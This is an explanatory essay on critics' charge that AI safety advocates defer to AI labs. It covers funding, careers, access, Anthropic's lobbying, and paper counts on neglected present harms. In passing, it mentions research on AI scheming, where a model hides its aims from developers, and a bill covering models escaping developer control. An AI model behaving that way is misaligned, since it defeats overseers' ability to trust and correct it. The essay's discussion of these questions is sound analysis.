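# The charge that AI safety advocacy defers to industry, and the dispute over how outsiders should engage with AI labs

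## Who accuses AI safety advocates of deferring to industry, and of what

AI safety advocates are researchers, funders and campaigners who want to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. Much of their work concerns a few companies, known in the field as labs, that develop the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since about 2022, a growing number of critics have accused safety advocates of being too close to these companies and of neglecting people AI already harms.

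Most of the critics come from universities or from civil society groups such as unions, rights groups, charities and community organisations. Many are justice advocates, who judge AI by its effects on workers, racial minorities, poorer countries and local communities. They allege deference, though they do not all use that word. An advocate defers to industry by softening or dropping a position because a lab would object, or by letting labs define the problem. The second is harder to detect because it can happen without a lab asking for anything or an advocate giving anything up.

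### The parties

Safety advocates differ in how close they are to the labs. Some are lab employees who do safety research on their own company's models. Others, such as the nonprofit METR, test models from outside and need the labs' cooperation to do it well. Much of the early funding for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) estimated that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, and described the result as a pipeline of talent into labs, universities, think tanks and the US government.

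That pipeline suits what campaigners call an inside game, which seeks change through jobs, advice and good relations with companies and officials. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes this as the movement's traditional approach, and reports that some advocates have turned to protests and hunger strikes in the past two years. These tactics are part of the outside game, which also includes lawsuits, strikes, publicity and pressure for binding law. PauseAI organises demonstrations, and ControlAI, another campaign group, pays popular YouTube creators to cover the risks. One such video drew 1.6 million views, according to the Inquirer.

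The best-known critic is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020. Her job there ended after she refused a demand to take her name off a paper about large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned, according to TIME. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) describes as a group of academics, activists and engineers. The AI Now Institute, a research and policy organisation, concentrates on the power of large technology firms. Its recent work includes a statement to Congress on jobs and affordability and research on data centres.

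Other critics represent people who bear the burdens of AI directly. Data workers label, rate, filter or write the data that companies use to train and test AI systems, usually for low pay, and some have formed associations, in Kenya among other places. Civil rights and environmental groups object to discriminatory systems and to the power and water that data centres use. In this debate, an affected community is any group that bears the effects of an AI system or its infrastructure, whether or not its members use the system. Most of these organisations direct their complaints at the companies. The people who have turned the same grievances into a case against safety advocates are largely researchers and writers.

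The dispute stems partly from the word "safety". In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from the simplest definition, on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems counts as AI safety. On that definition, a study of wrongful arrests caused by face recognition is safety work. They argue that this definition fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Critics tend to go further and treat "AI safety" as the name of a community with its own donors, vocabulary and career paths that has claimed a general term for itself.

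The two camps mostly ignore each other in their research papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers from AI safety and from AI ethics, which is the academic field closest to the justice advocates, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field. About 95% did not engage substantially. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other side, and ethics papers were more likely to do so than safety papers. Kasirzadeh lists Google DeepMind among her affiliations, an example of how mixed these communities are. Readers looking for the charge of deference therefore have to turn mainly to essays, open letters and interviews.

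### The first statements, 2022 and 2023

Gebru made an early version of this charge in a 2022 essay for Wired, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". She argued that effective altruists treat the arrival of human-level AI as inevitable and conclude that the right people should build it first. She pointed to the movement's rich supporters, naming Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and to the money reaching universities. She added that many of the people who warned of dangerous AI were also building large language models, in a race that rewarded carelessness. Her evidence shows that some funders of safety research also invest in AI, but it does not by itself show that their interests changed what the researchers concluded, and defenders of effective altruism pressed this point.

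The argument reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Three days later, four researchers replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). The letter had cited their 2021 paper on language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots". They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but objected to nearly everything else in it. They argued that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored three present harms: the exploitation of workers together with mass theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.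 They blamed this focus on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

The letter's signatories had written that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Gebru and her three colleagues agreed, and added that academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" should not make those decisions either. They wanted a say for migrants, gig workers, artists and the people who develop trauma from filtering the outputs of AI systems. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that the letter asserted priorities that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was one of the institute's main donors. Mitchell worked for the AI company Hugging Face, so industry ties evidently don't determine which side a person takes.

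The pause letter is an odd case of deference, since its signatories asked the labs to stop their most important work. They also asked whether society should automate away all the jobs, but that question is about future workers, and the four authors were writing about workers now.

On 8 May 2023 sixteen women and non-binary experts on technology and human rights issued Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers (2023), published by the media-rights group Free Press. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google the week before and warned of the danger from digital intelligence. When CNN asked him about earlier whistleblowers, Hinton replied that Gebru's concerns were not as "existential" as his own. The signatories, among them Gebru, Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles and Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, rejected "the premise that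 only wealthy white men get to decide" what threatens a society's existence. They wrote that the present risk is existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum or a person whom a biased system shuts out of banking. They asked editors and officials to consult the communities that technology harms most. They directed their complaint about who gets a hearing at journalists, officials and technology executives more than at safety researchers.

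Three weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton and more than 350 others (Goudarzi, 2023). According to Popular Science, critics responded that companies were already profiting from exploited labour and stolen data and adding to climate change. Critics had previously inferred the closeness of advocates and labs from grants and career histories, but now the heads of the labs had publicly signed the same statement as the people warning about them.

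### Four claims

The accusations that have followed combine four different claims. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

**Dependence** is the claim that money, jobs and access tie advocates to labs. As a remedy, Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that research incentives need to be "decoupled from corporations or the military". A list of donors is not enough to establish dependence, because a grant from someone who made a fortune in software, a salary from a lab, and a lab's revocable permission to test its model are different kinds of tie.

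The charge of **omission** is that workers, places and communities are missing from the safety agenda. Silva (2026) offers the most systematic recent version in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society. She used language models to help sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Of the 2,182 classified as safety research, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. These counts partly reflect how she sorted the papers. She assigned each paper to a single main class and defined discrimination as a subject of ethics, so a paper chiefly about racial harm would not count as safety research even if its authors called it that. She would answer that she took the definition from the institutions that govern the field, and that she is criticizing them for defining safety this way.

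**Distraction** is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument. According to the argument, talent, funding and attention are finite, and improbable catastrophes use up what the victims of actual harms need. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, supports the claim with a chronology in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He notes that US and EU policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement, and some months later she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence does not by itself show that one event caused another, since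 much else happened in European politics in between. The claim also assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed, which is an empirical question.

**Cover** is the claim, usually called safetywashing, that companies use the language or research of safety to improve their reputations without changing what they build or sell. A related accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2026, Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* that executives market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. The AI Now Institute argues in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have replaced the strict testing customary for nuclear and military systems with looser exercises of their own, which they still call "safety".

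Chen (2023), the policy director of Data & Society, fears in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that activists who accept "safe AI" as their goal will end up administering audits, no longer in a position to ask whether companies should be gathering the data or exploiting workers at all. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Chen compares it to a case described by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, the phrase made lawful violence by the police seem legitimate, and reformers ended up improving police procedure.

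One of these charges can be true of someone when another is false. A campaigner who has never taken a lab's money may still give no thought to data workers, and a researcher on a lab's payroll may denounce the lab. The critics also have different targets. Kayser-Bril writes about executives and says almost nothing about independent advocates, while Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats extinction as a story that the industry itself imposed. If executives exploit a warning, that counts against the people who first gave it only if they helped, or saw what was happening and kept quiet. Some critics also share the concern about long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch says in its position paper that it takes those risks seriously, but objects to superintelligence crowding out everything else.

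Another complaint is that meetings between labs and outsiders can amount to feelgood engagement, which leaves both sides content but gives the outsiders no power over decisions. The term describes the outcome and implies nothing about motive. A lab's staff may listen sincerely and the guests may leave feeling heard, yet the product may still ship on schedule and unchanged. In participation washing, by contrast, the host consults people to look legitimate and never intends to act on what they say. Feelgood engagement also differs from deference, since the guests may have spoken freely, but it can lead to deference if they start softening their criticism to keep being invited. Critics have raised this worry about outsiders' participation in the AI summits, for example, where the AI Now Institute's director was one of three civil society representatives.

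### Critics within the safety movement, and the reply

Some of the harshest criticism of the labs has come from safety advocates. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Other critics fault the movement itself. Remmelt, who argues that no one could control human-level AI well enough to keep it safe, still writes about AI safety but has left effective altruism over what he calls its "overreaches". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* attributes the movement's weakness to insularity, because for years the discussion included researchers, executives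 and the policymakers they could reach, but not the public. Coxon and Gebru agree that the labs behave irresponsibly but disagree about whether AI could kill everyone.

Safety advocates give several answers to the charge, though few would give all of them. They argue that the danger is real and would deserve attention no matter who else benefits from raising it. They also say that access gives them influence, because a researcher inside a lab or an evaluator with early access can find and fix faults that a protester never sees. Many add that discrimination, labour conditions and pollution already have their own scholars, laws and campaigns, while few people work on loss of control. Some agree with the critics about what is missing and want alliances with them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) disputes the suspicion that companies invented the worry. He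 cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. He also points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology.

Alexander's evidence is strong against the theory that executives made up the danger to sell software, though a belief held sincerely in 2013 can still be good for business in 2026. The evidence does not address the charges of dependence or omission.

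## How to test whether safety advocates depend on the labs

Showing that an advocate defers to a lab requires evidence that the advocate gave way in a dispute where their stated goal conflicted with the lab's interest. A list of ties is not enough. A fair test therefore has four steps: tracing the money, tracing careers, finding out who controls access and publication, and then checking how advocates acted in disputes where a lab stood to lose something.

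How advocates act is the most important evidence, because the other evidence is ambiguous. A researcher who owns shares in a lab may still testify against it, and a volunteer who has never met a lab employee may repeat the lab's talking points out of admiration. It also matters which disputes the test examines. Labs and safety advocates both want models that follow instructions reliably, since an unreliable model is a poor product, so their agreement about technical research is weak evidence of dependence. They disagree about outside constraints, such as audits, penalties, a regulator's power to stop a release, or a promise to pause that could lose a company its lead.

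### Money

For any grant, it helps to know how much of the recipient's budget it covers, how fast the donor could withdraw it, and whether the donor would lose money if the recipient's work hurt a lab. Some of the largest early donors to AI safety stood to lose money this way because they had invested in Anthropic.

Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI and promised to put safety first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in its first funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million about a year later for non-voting shares. All three also funded safety work. Bankman-Fried's grant fund dissolved after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. It gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced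 AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

Remmelt Ellen, a safety writer who left effective altruism, argued in September 2025 that supporting Anthropic had been a mistake. He says its founders had already sped up AI at OpenAI, where within three years they trained language models on about 100 times more data with 10,000 times more computing power. They then started a company that competed with OpenAI on what its models could do. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he attributes most of that to this group. He thinks none of their safety research could make up for the lost time.

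Tallinn replied in the comments that it was fair to criticise someone worried about AI for investing in it, but he doubted that his money had made much difference. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that without him and Moskovitz, Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital from the start. He described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". This makes some sense, because if AI advances quickly, his shares gain value just when safety work needs more money. He conceded that having "aligned" investors may have helped the company recruit, and said he had hesitated because investing risked signalling approval. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had the same chance to invest, declined partly for that reason and partly because he feared becoming biased in Anthropic's favour.

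Tallinn's argument about speed is stronger than Ellen's, at least for Anthropic's first funding round, because much of the acceleration Ellen describes happened at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. A $30 million grant to OpenAI supports Ellen's case better. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, advised on the grant while sharing a home with Dario Amodei. Ellen argues that the grant kept OpenAI afloat after Elon Musk left and reassured sceptical safety researchers.

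Tallinn's defence, though, supports much of the charge of dependence. If a donor's fortune rises with the value of AI companies, so does the budget for safety work, and a group that depends on that budget has a financial reason to hope the companies do well. Neither Ellen nor Tallinn named a group that had changed its position for this reason. One newcomer to the field, commenting on the same essay, had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to advocate safety policies in public because of the possible effect on Anthropic. This is hearsay, but it is the right kind of claim to investigate because it concerns what people did with the money.

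### Careers

Staff also move between the same organisations. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading labs, and that METR has also hired from Coefficient Giving and from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, was for a time a trustee of Anthropic, and went on to lead safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of this is hard to avoid in a small field, since most people who know how to test the largest models learned by building them. Still, evaluators who may want a job at a lab later have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

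80,000 Hours became the centre of a dispute because its job board lists positions at labs. In 2023 Ellen complained to its staff that some of these jobs had little to do with safety. They included an IT support engineer and a full-stack software engineer at OpenAI, and a prompt engineer at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours described the jobs on its board as "handpicked" to help readers with the world's most pressing problems, and Ellen suspected that more than half of those readers knew little about the risks of working at a lab. 80,000 Hours removed one listing. About nine months later, most of the others or similar ones were still up, and Ellen made the complaint public.

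In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen argues that even safety researchers do harm on balance by working at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. He thinks they cannot catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also argues that methods for controlling a model's behavior make it easier to sell, that a paper about a dangerous ability can prompt someone else to build it, and that managers facing competition can move safety staff to commercial work. Ellen, who is part of the AI safety movement, accuses the labs of safetywashing, because a visible safety team helps them recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

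Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues disagreed, and believed that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in a non-safety role. In a longer article, he urged "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm. He also argued there that a careful leading project could help prevent a catastrophe, and that the skills and connections are valuable. Ellen answered that people click through to a vacancy without reading the article, and proposed linking to its warnings on each lab listing. Another reader asked whether a recommendation from a group known for doing good improves a lab's reputation, and whether that harm outweighs the benefit of having worried people inside the lab.

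Other participants defended lab jobs on grounds Hilton had not used. They argued that if a safety-minded candidate refuses a job, someone less concerned will probably take it, and the safetywashing will continue anyway. Beliefs within an organisation also tend to converge, so a lab full of people who never hear the case for caution will become more reckless. Finally, staff can blow the whistle, which outsiders cannot do. Ellen called this last point his crux. He would have some hope for lab jobs if employees exposed bad practice, and he asked why none had.

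Some have since spoken out, including Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic. That weakens the suggestion that people who join a lab go quiet, though both spoke as they left or afterwards. Ellen wanted something more specific, such as evidence that would help a lawsuit over training data.

The dispute is mainly about consequences, and either side could be right even if 80,000 Hours deferred to no one. It would be a sign of deference if its staff thought a job listing was harmful but kept it because a lab would object to its removal. Ellen gave no example of this. In a correction to his essay, he acknowledged that by September 2025 the Anthropic jobs on the board were all at least loosely related to safety.

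### Access and publication

Researchers who study AI from outside usually need data or access that only a company can give them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the technology industry generates and controls the data used to study it, which is not true of the regulated industry in most sciences of global importance. The technology industry has also long been a major source of funding for this research. An evaluator embedded in a lab depends on access that the lab can withdraw. An outsider assessing such an arrangement should ask who can end the access, who sees a draft before publication, and what the company may cut.

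Control is tighter inside the labs. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments concerned appearances. People also avoided starting projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. These accounts come from anonymous former staff of one company. If they are accurate, counting the critical papers a lab has published will understate what its researchers know.

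Contracts can have the same effect. Anthropic asked some departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from disparaging the company or revealing that they had signed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum that many safety researchers use, made this public in July 2024. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company was removing such terms and would not enforce the old ones. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, said his was very explicit that he could not. Before that summer, observers could learn little from the silence of former Anthropic employees.

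### Shared ideas

The charge of deference also covers advocates who let labs define the problem, but funding and contracts are weak evidence of that. The closest study is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024). It examines how the field sustains itself, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. In its account, recruitment and research reinforce each other, and members spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence how others think about AI.

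Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when large amounts of Bankman-Fried's money were coming in. She wanted to see how people outside the circle joined it. Some were computer science professors who accepted a grant to buy themselves out of a term's teaching without looking into the donor's aims. Others told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

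The study describes the community closely but does not measure its dependence on labs. It deliberately leaves out parallel communities, so it cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than, say, AI ethics. It appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work, after earlier reviewers had found several of the papers too negative about the field. The editors had understandable reasons for this arrangement, but critics object to the same kind of closeness in AI safety.

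Criticism of the field's insularity has continued in 2026. Silva calls the field "dynamic, yet insular" and notes that it developed mainly outside universities. She connects this to the labs' own safety frameworks, which their staff designed without consulting the communities affected. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and her colleagues to warn of an intellectual monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation and gives a small group outsized influence over policy. The paper proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would publish their materials and disclose the results of adversarial tests, so that outsiders could check their claims.

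Transformer's account gives some idea of why the field is insular. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. One answered, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said they did not know how to write such papers or had no time. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, objects that even the fastest conference takes three months, which is a long time in AI. Insularity is also a problem in research on scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its developers. A group of critics warned that a small set of overlapping authors, already convinced of the danger, may read too much into a model's behaviour.

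An insular field can make mistakes like this without a company's influence. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement, told Hendrix that AI safety and the leading labs grew out of the same body of techno-utopian ideas. If so, they would hold similar views even if no money had ever passed between them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which launched the field of AI alignment, is older than any of the labs, so on the central question of what is dangerous about AI, the labs may have taken their definition from the advocates. Critics could still object to that definition, but they would need an explanation other than capture.

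### Conduct when interests part

The best recent case began on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the federal government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The bill would also override, or pre-empt, some state AI laws.

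Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. He thought it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and saw it as Anthropic's "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns".

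Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) countered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that anyone who circulates a bill is showing what they are asking for, and that lawmakers will treat it as a starting point. Anthropic said it would revise the text.

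Hashim's article is especially useful for testing dependence because of its funding. He writes for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient Giving's main donor was one of Anthropic's first investors. Someone who knew only about this funding would have predicted a gentler article. But it is only one article, and a writer loses little by joining in when many people are already angry.

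A few months earlier, in June, Anthropic had publicly taken a different line, telling Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Google lobbied for pre-emption. That spring, a dozen congressional aides, some working for members drafting a federal bill, took an industry-funded trip to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*).

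The labs do not always want the same policies. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. An advocate who takes either side on that bill will agree with at least one lab, so agreement with a lab is weak evidence of deference unless the advocate previously wanted something different.

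The table sets the federal dispute beside three others.

| Dispute | What the labs wanted | What safety advocates did |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, a California safety bill, 2024 | OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for no enforcement before harm was imminent and no new state agency, then wrote a mildly favourable letter once legislators had amended the bill. | The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called one Anthropic request a "cynical procedural move". |
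| RAISE Act, a New York safety bill, 2025 | Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, warned that large fines for minor violations put smaller companies at risk. | Safety advocates called this false. The bill's author, Alex Bores, said that it covered only companies spending over $100 million on computing for a final training run. |
| Federal pre-emption of state laws, 2025–26 | Google sought it. Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state laws, then circulated a draft that would override some of them. | Hashim and Mowshowitz attacked Anthropic's draft. |
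| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped what many had read as a promise to pause if risks grew too high, arguing that restraint by one company hands the lead to less careful rivals. | Writers in the movement criticised the change and asked an Anthropic employee, who had promised to quit over a wilful breach, why this was not one. |

Safety groups have objected to bills that override state laws even when no lab wrote the bills. After Trahan and Obernolte released a draft in June 2026 that would suspend state rules for three years, a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

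Some of the most detailed attacks on Anthropic's lobbying have come from people who share its stated concerns, and they often compare its statements over time. In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that the law should require tests and audits at regular points during training, and that models should have to pass before release. A year later his company lobbied against letting California act before a catastrophe was close. In 2025, while opposing the ten-year ban, he wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome". Critics pointed out that this standard would rule out even the weakened SB 1047.

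They also object to how Anthropic has changed its scaling policy, which sets out the protections more capable models will need. In the October 2023 version, Anthropic promised to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause training. It later removed that promise without announcing the change. In May 2025, a week before releasing the first model that triggered stricter security rules, it narrowed their protection against theft by its own employees.

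Anthropic defended its position on SB 1047 by saying that the field was too young for fixed rules. Its own policy was the first in the industry and less than a year old, and applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities. That is a reasonable argument against writing detailed standards into law. Anthropic also resisted audits of whether companies follow their own standards, and the argument is weaker there. By one critic's count, legislators fully met five of the company's nine requests and partly met three. Supporters of the bill welcomed Amodei's later letter to the governor as one of the most helpful developments of the campaign, but the governor vetoed the bill.

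Two allegations about that campaign bear on the test. Critics say that Anthropic softened its opposition because its own staff pushed back, which would be a success for the inside game. They also say that its early opposition made some organisations close to effective altruism less willing to spend resources supporting the bill. If the second allegation is true, groups that wanted a safety law held back because a friendly lab disliked it, which is deference. The critic who made this allegation named no organisation and gave no documents. A group might also have held back because it thought the bill would fail, or because it found Anthropic's arguments convincing.

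The public record shows that many safety advocates oppose the labs when their interests conflict, and some do so despite financial ties. The record has less evidence about groups that need a lab's permission for their daily work, and those groups have the most to lose. The four disputes also don't show whether advocates share the labs' view of which harms matter, which is part of the charge. All four concern catastrophic risk, so an advocate could oppose the labs in every one and still share that view.

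### Capture without intent

Some critics inside the movement argue that Anthropic's wealth can skew safety work even if everyone acts in good faith, so looking for a guilty party misses the danger. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes. Effective altruism encouraged people to join AI companies, and some became rich there. Many of them will now give on the movement's advice, including to organisations that evaluate their employer. The critics expect these donors to see tests that feed into company policy as useful and campaigns to halt AI development as misguided. Over several years, the groups that run the tests would grow and those that campaign for a halt would shrink, without anyone threatening a grantee.

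Hiring adds to the effect, since people who think Anthropic is a mistake rarely apply to work there. After joining, employees hear the company's view of safety from colleagues and friends, and this feels like learning to them.

Those who argue that funding makes safety advocates dependent on the labs accept that donors always fund what they believe in, but compare the situation to a drug company paying the institute that tests its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the scientists honest, the institute becomes less able to report that a drug does not work. This pressure is partly offset by governments in Britain, the United States and the European Union, which now pay for safety work, as do foundations with no roots in effective altruism. Anthropic's thousands of employees also hold a range of views, and some may fund its critics.

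The mechanism is plausible and has precedents in medicine and tobacco, but a committed critic can make it fit any outcome. Such a critic can take silence from safety groups as evidence that the labs have captured them, and protest as evidence that the capture is not yet complete. A useful test needs predictions that could turn out to be false. One effective altruist who set out the argument in 2026 made predictions for the next five years: money from Anthropic shares would come to exceed 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits; groups that recommend binding limits on labs would grow more slowly than the rest of the field; and METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR found money elsewhere. The author would accept being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings had led to binding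 limits on Anthropic.

These predictions are useful, but they mostly measure ties to the labs. A high share of Anthropic money would show that the conditions for capture exist. Slow growth at groups that want binding limits would be stronger evidence, although it could also mean that donors thought those groups badly run. A better test would compare organisations with and without lab ties on the same bill, and follow each one before and after it gained or lost a grant, a contract or access to a model. The structural argument would fail if tied groups were as likely as untied ones to support measures that the lab opposed, including when this lost them money or access, and if their funders kept supporting them afterwards. The argument would be stronger if groups changed position soon after receiving money, with no new evidence to explain the change.

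Researchers could start with SB 1047, because they can still interview the people involved. They would need to find out which organisations had planned to campaign for the bill, what each spent before and after Anthropic announced its objections, and what reasons staff gave one another at the time.

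## How to test whether safety work neglects present harms or distracts from them

Critics charge safety advocates with both omission and distraction, and people often confuse the two. The omission charge is that safety researchers neglect present harms in their work, which a count of research papers can test. The distraction charge is that their warnings lead the public, governments and donors to do less about those harms. Testing this requires comparing what people do after hearing the warnings with what they would have done without them. The first charge could be true and the second false, since safety researchers could ignore discrimination completely without taking money or attention from anyone who works on it.

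### What safety researchers study

The most detailed count is in *Whose Safety?*, for which Silva gathered the papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it by main focus into safety, ethics, reliability or everything else, and classed 8,374 papers as safety or ethics. A second pass, with longer instructions, removed papers that treated these concerns as a side issue, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. For each of these, the model recorded the topic, methods and evidence, and whether the abstract mentioned, even in one sentence, a harm that AI causes to people or social groups.

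Only 246 of the safety abstracts did so, or about 11%. The share hardly changed as the field grew. In 37% of the safety abstracts, the model found no harm of any kind. Safety and ethics researchers also relied on different evidence:

| Share of papers | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyse the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
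| Study people directly | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The 11% figure measures attention to harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, because the coding rules did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. An abstract warning only that a model could help someone start a pandemic would not qualify. This exclusion affects the 37% figure less, because the coding accepted safety language about attacks and dangerous outputs as a description of harm. Many of the abstracts that describe no harm probably just explain how a model works.

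The way Silva sorted the papers could explain why no safety paper named Black communities, so she added a check that did not depend on the sorting. Among all 254 papers that dealt substantially with race, only three described the racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others were about safety methods. For example, researchers had found that filters for toxic language can harm people who speak African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. Such papers are better evidence of omission than the absence of Black communities from the safety papers, because a harmful side effect of a safety method ought to be a safety problem on any definition.

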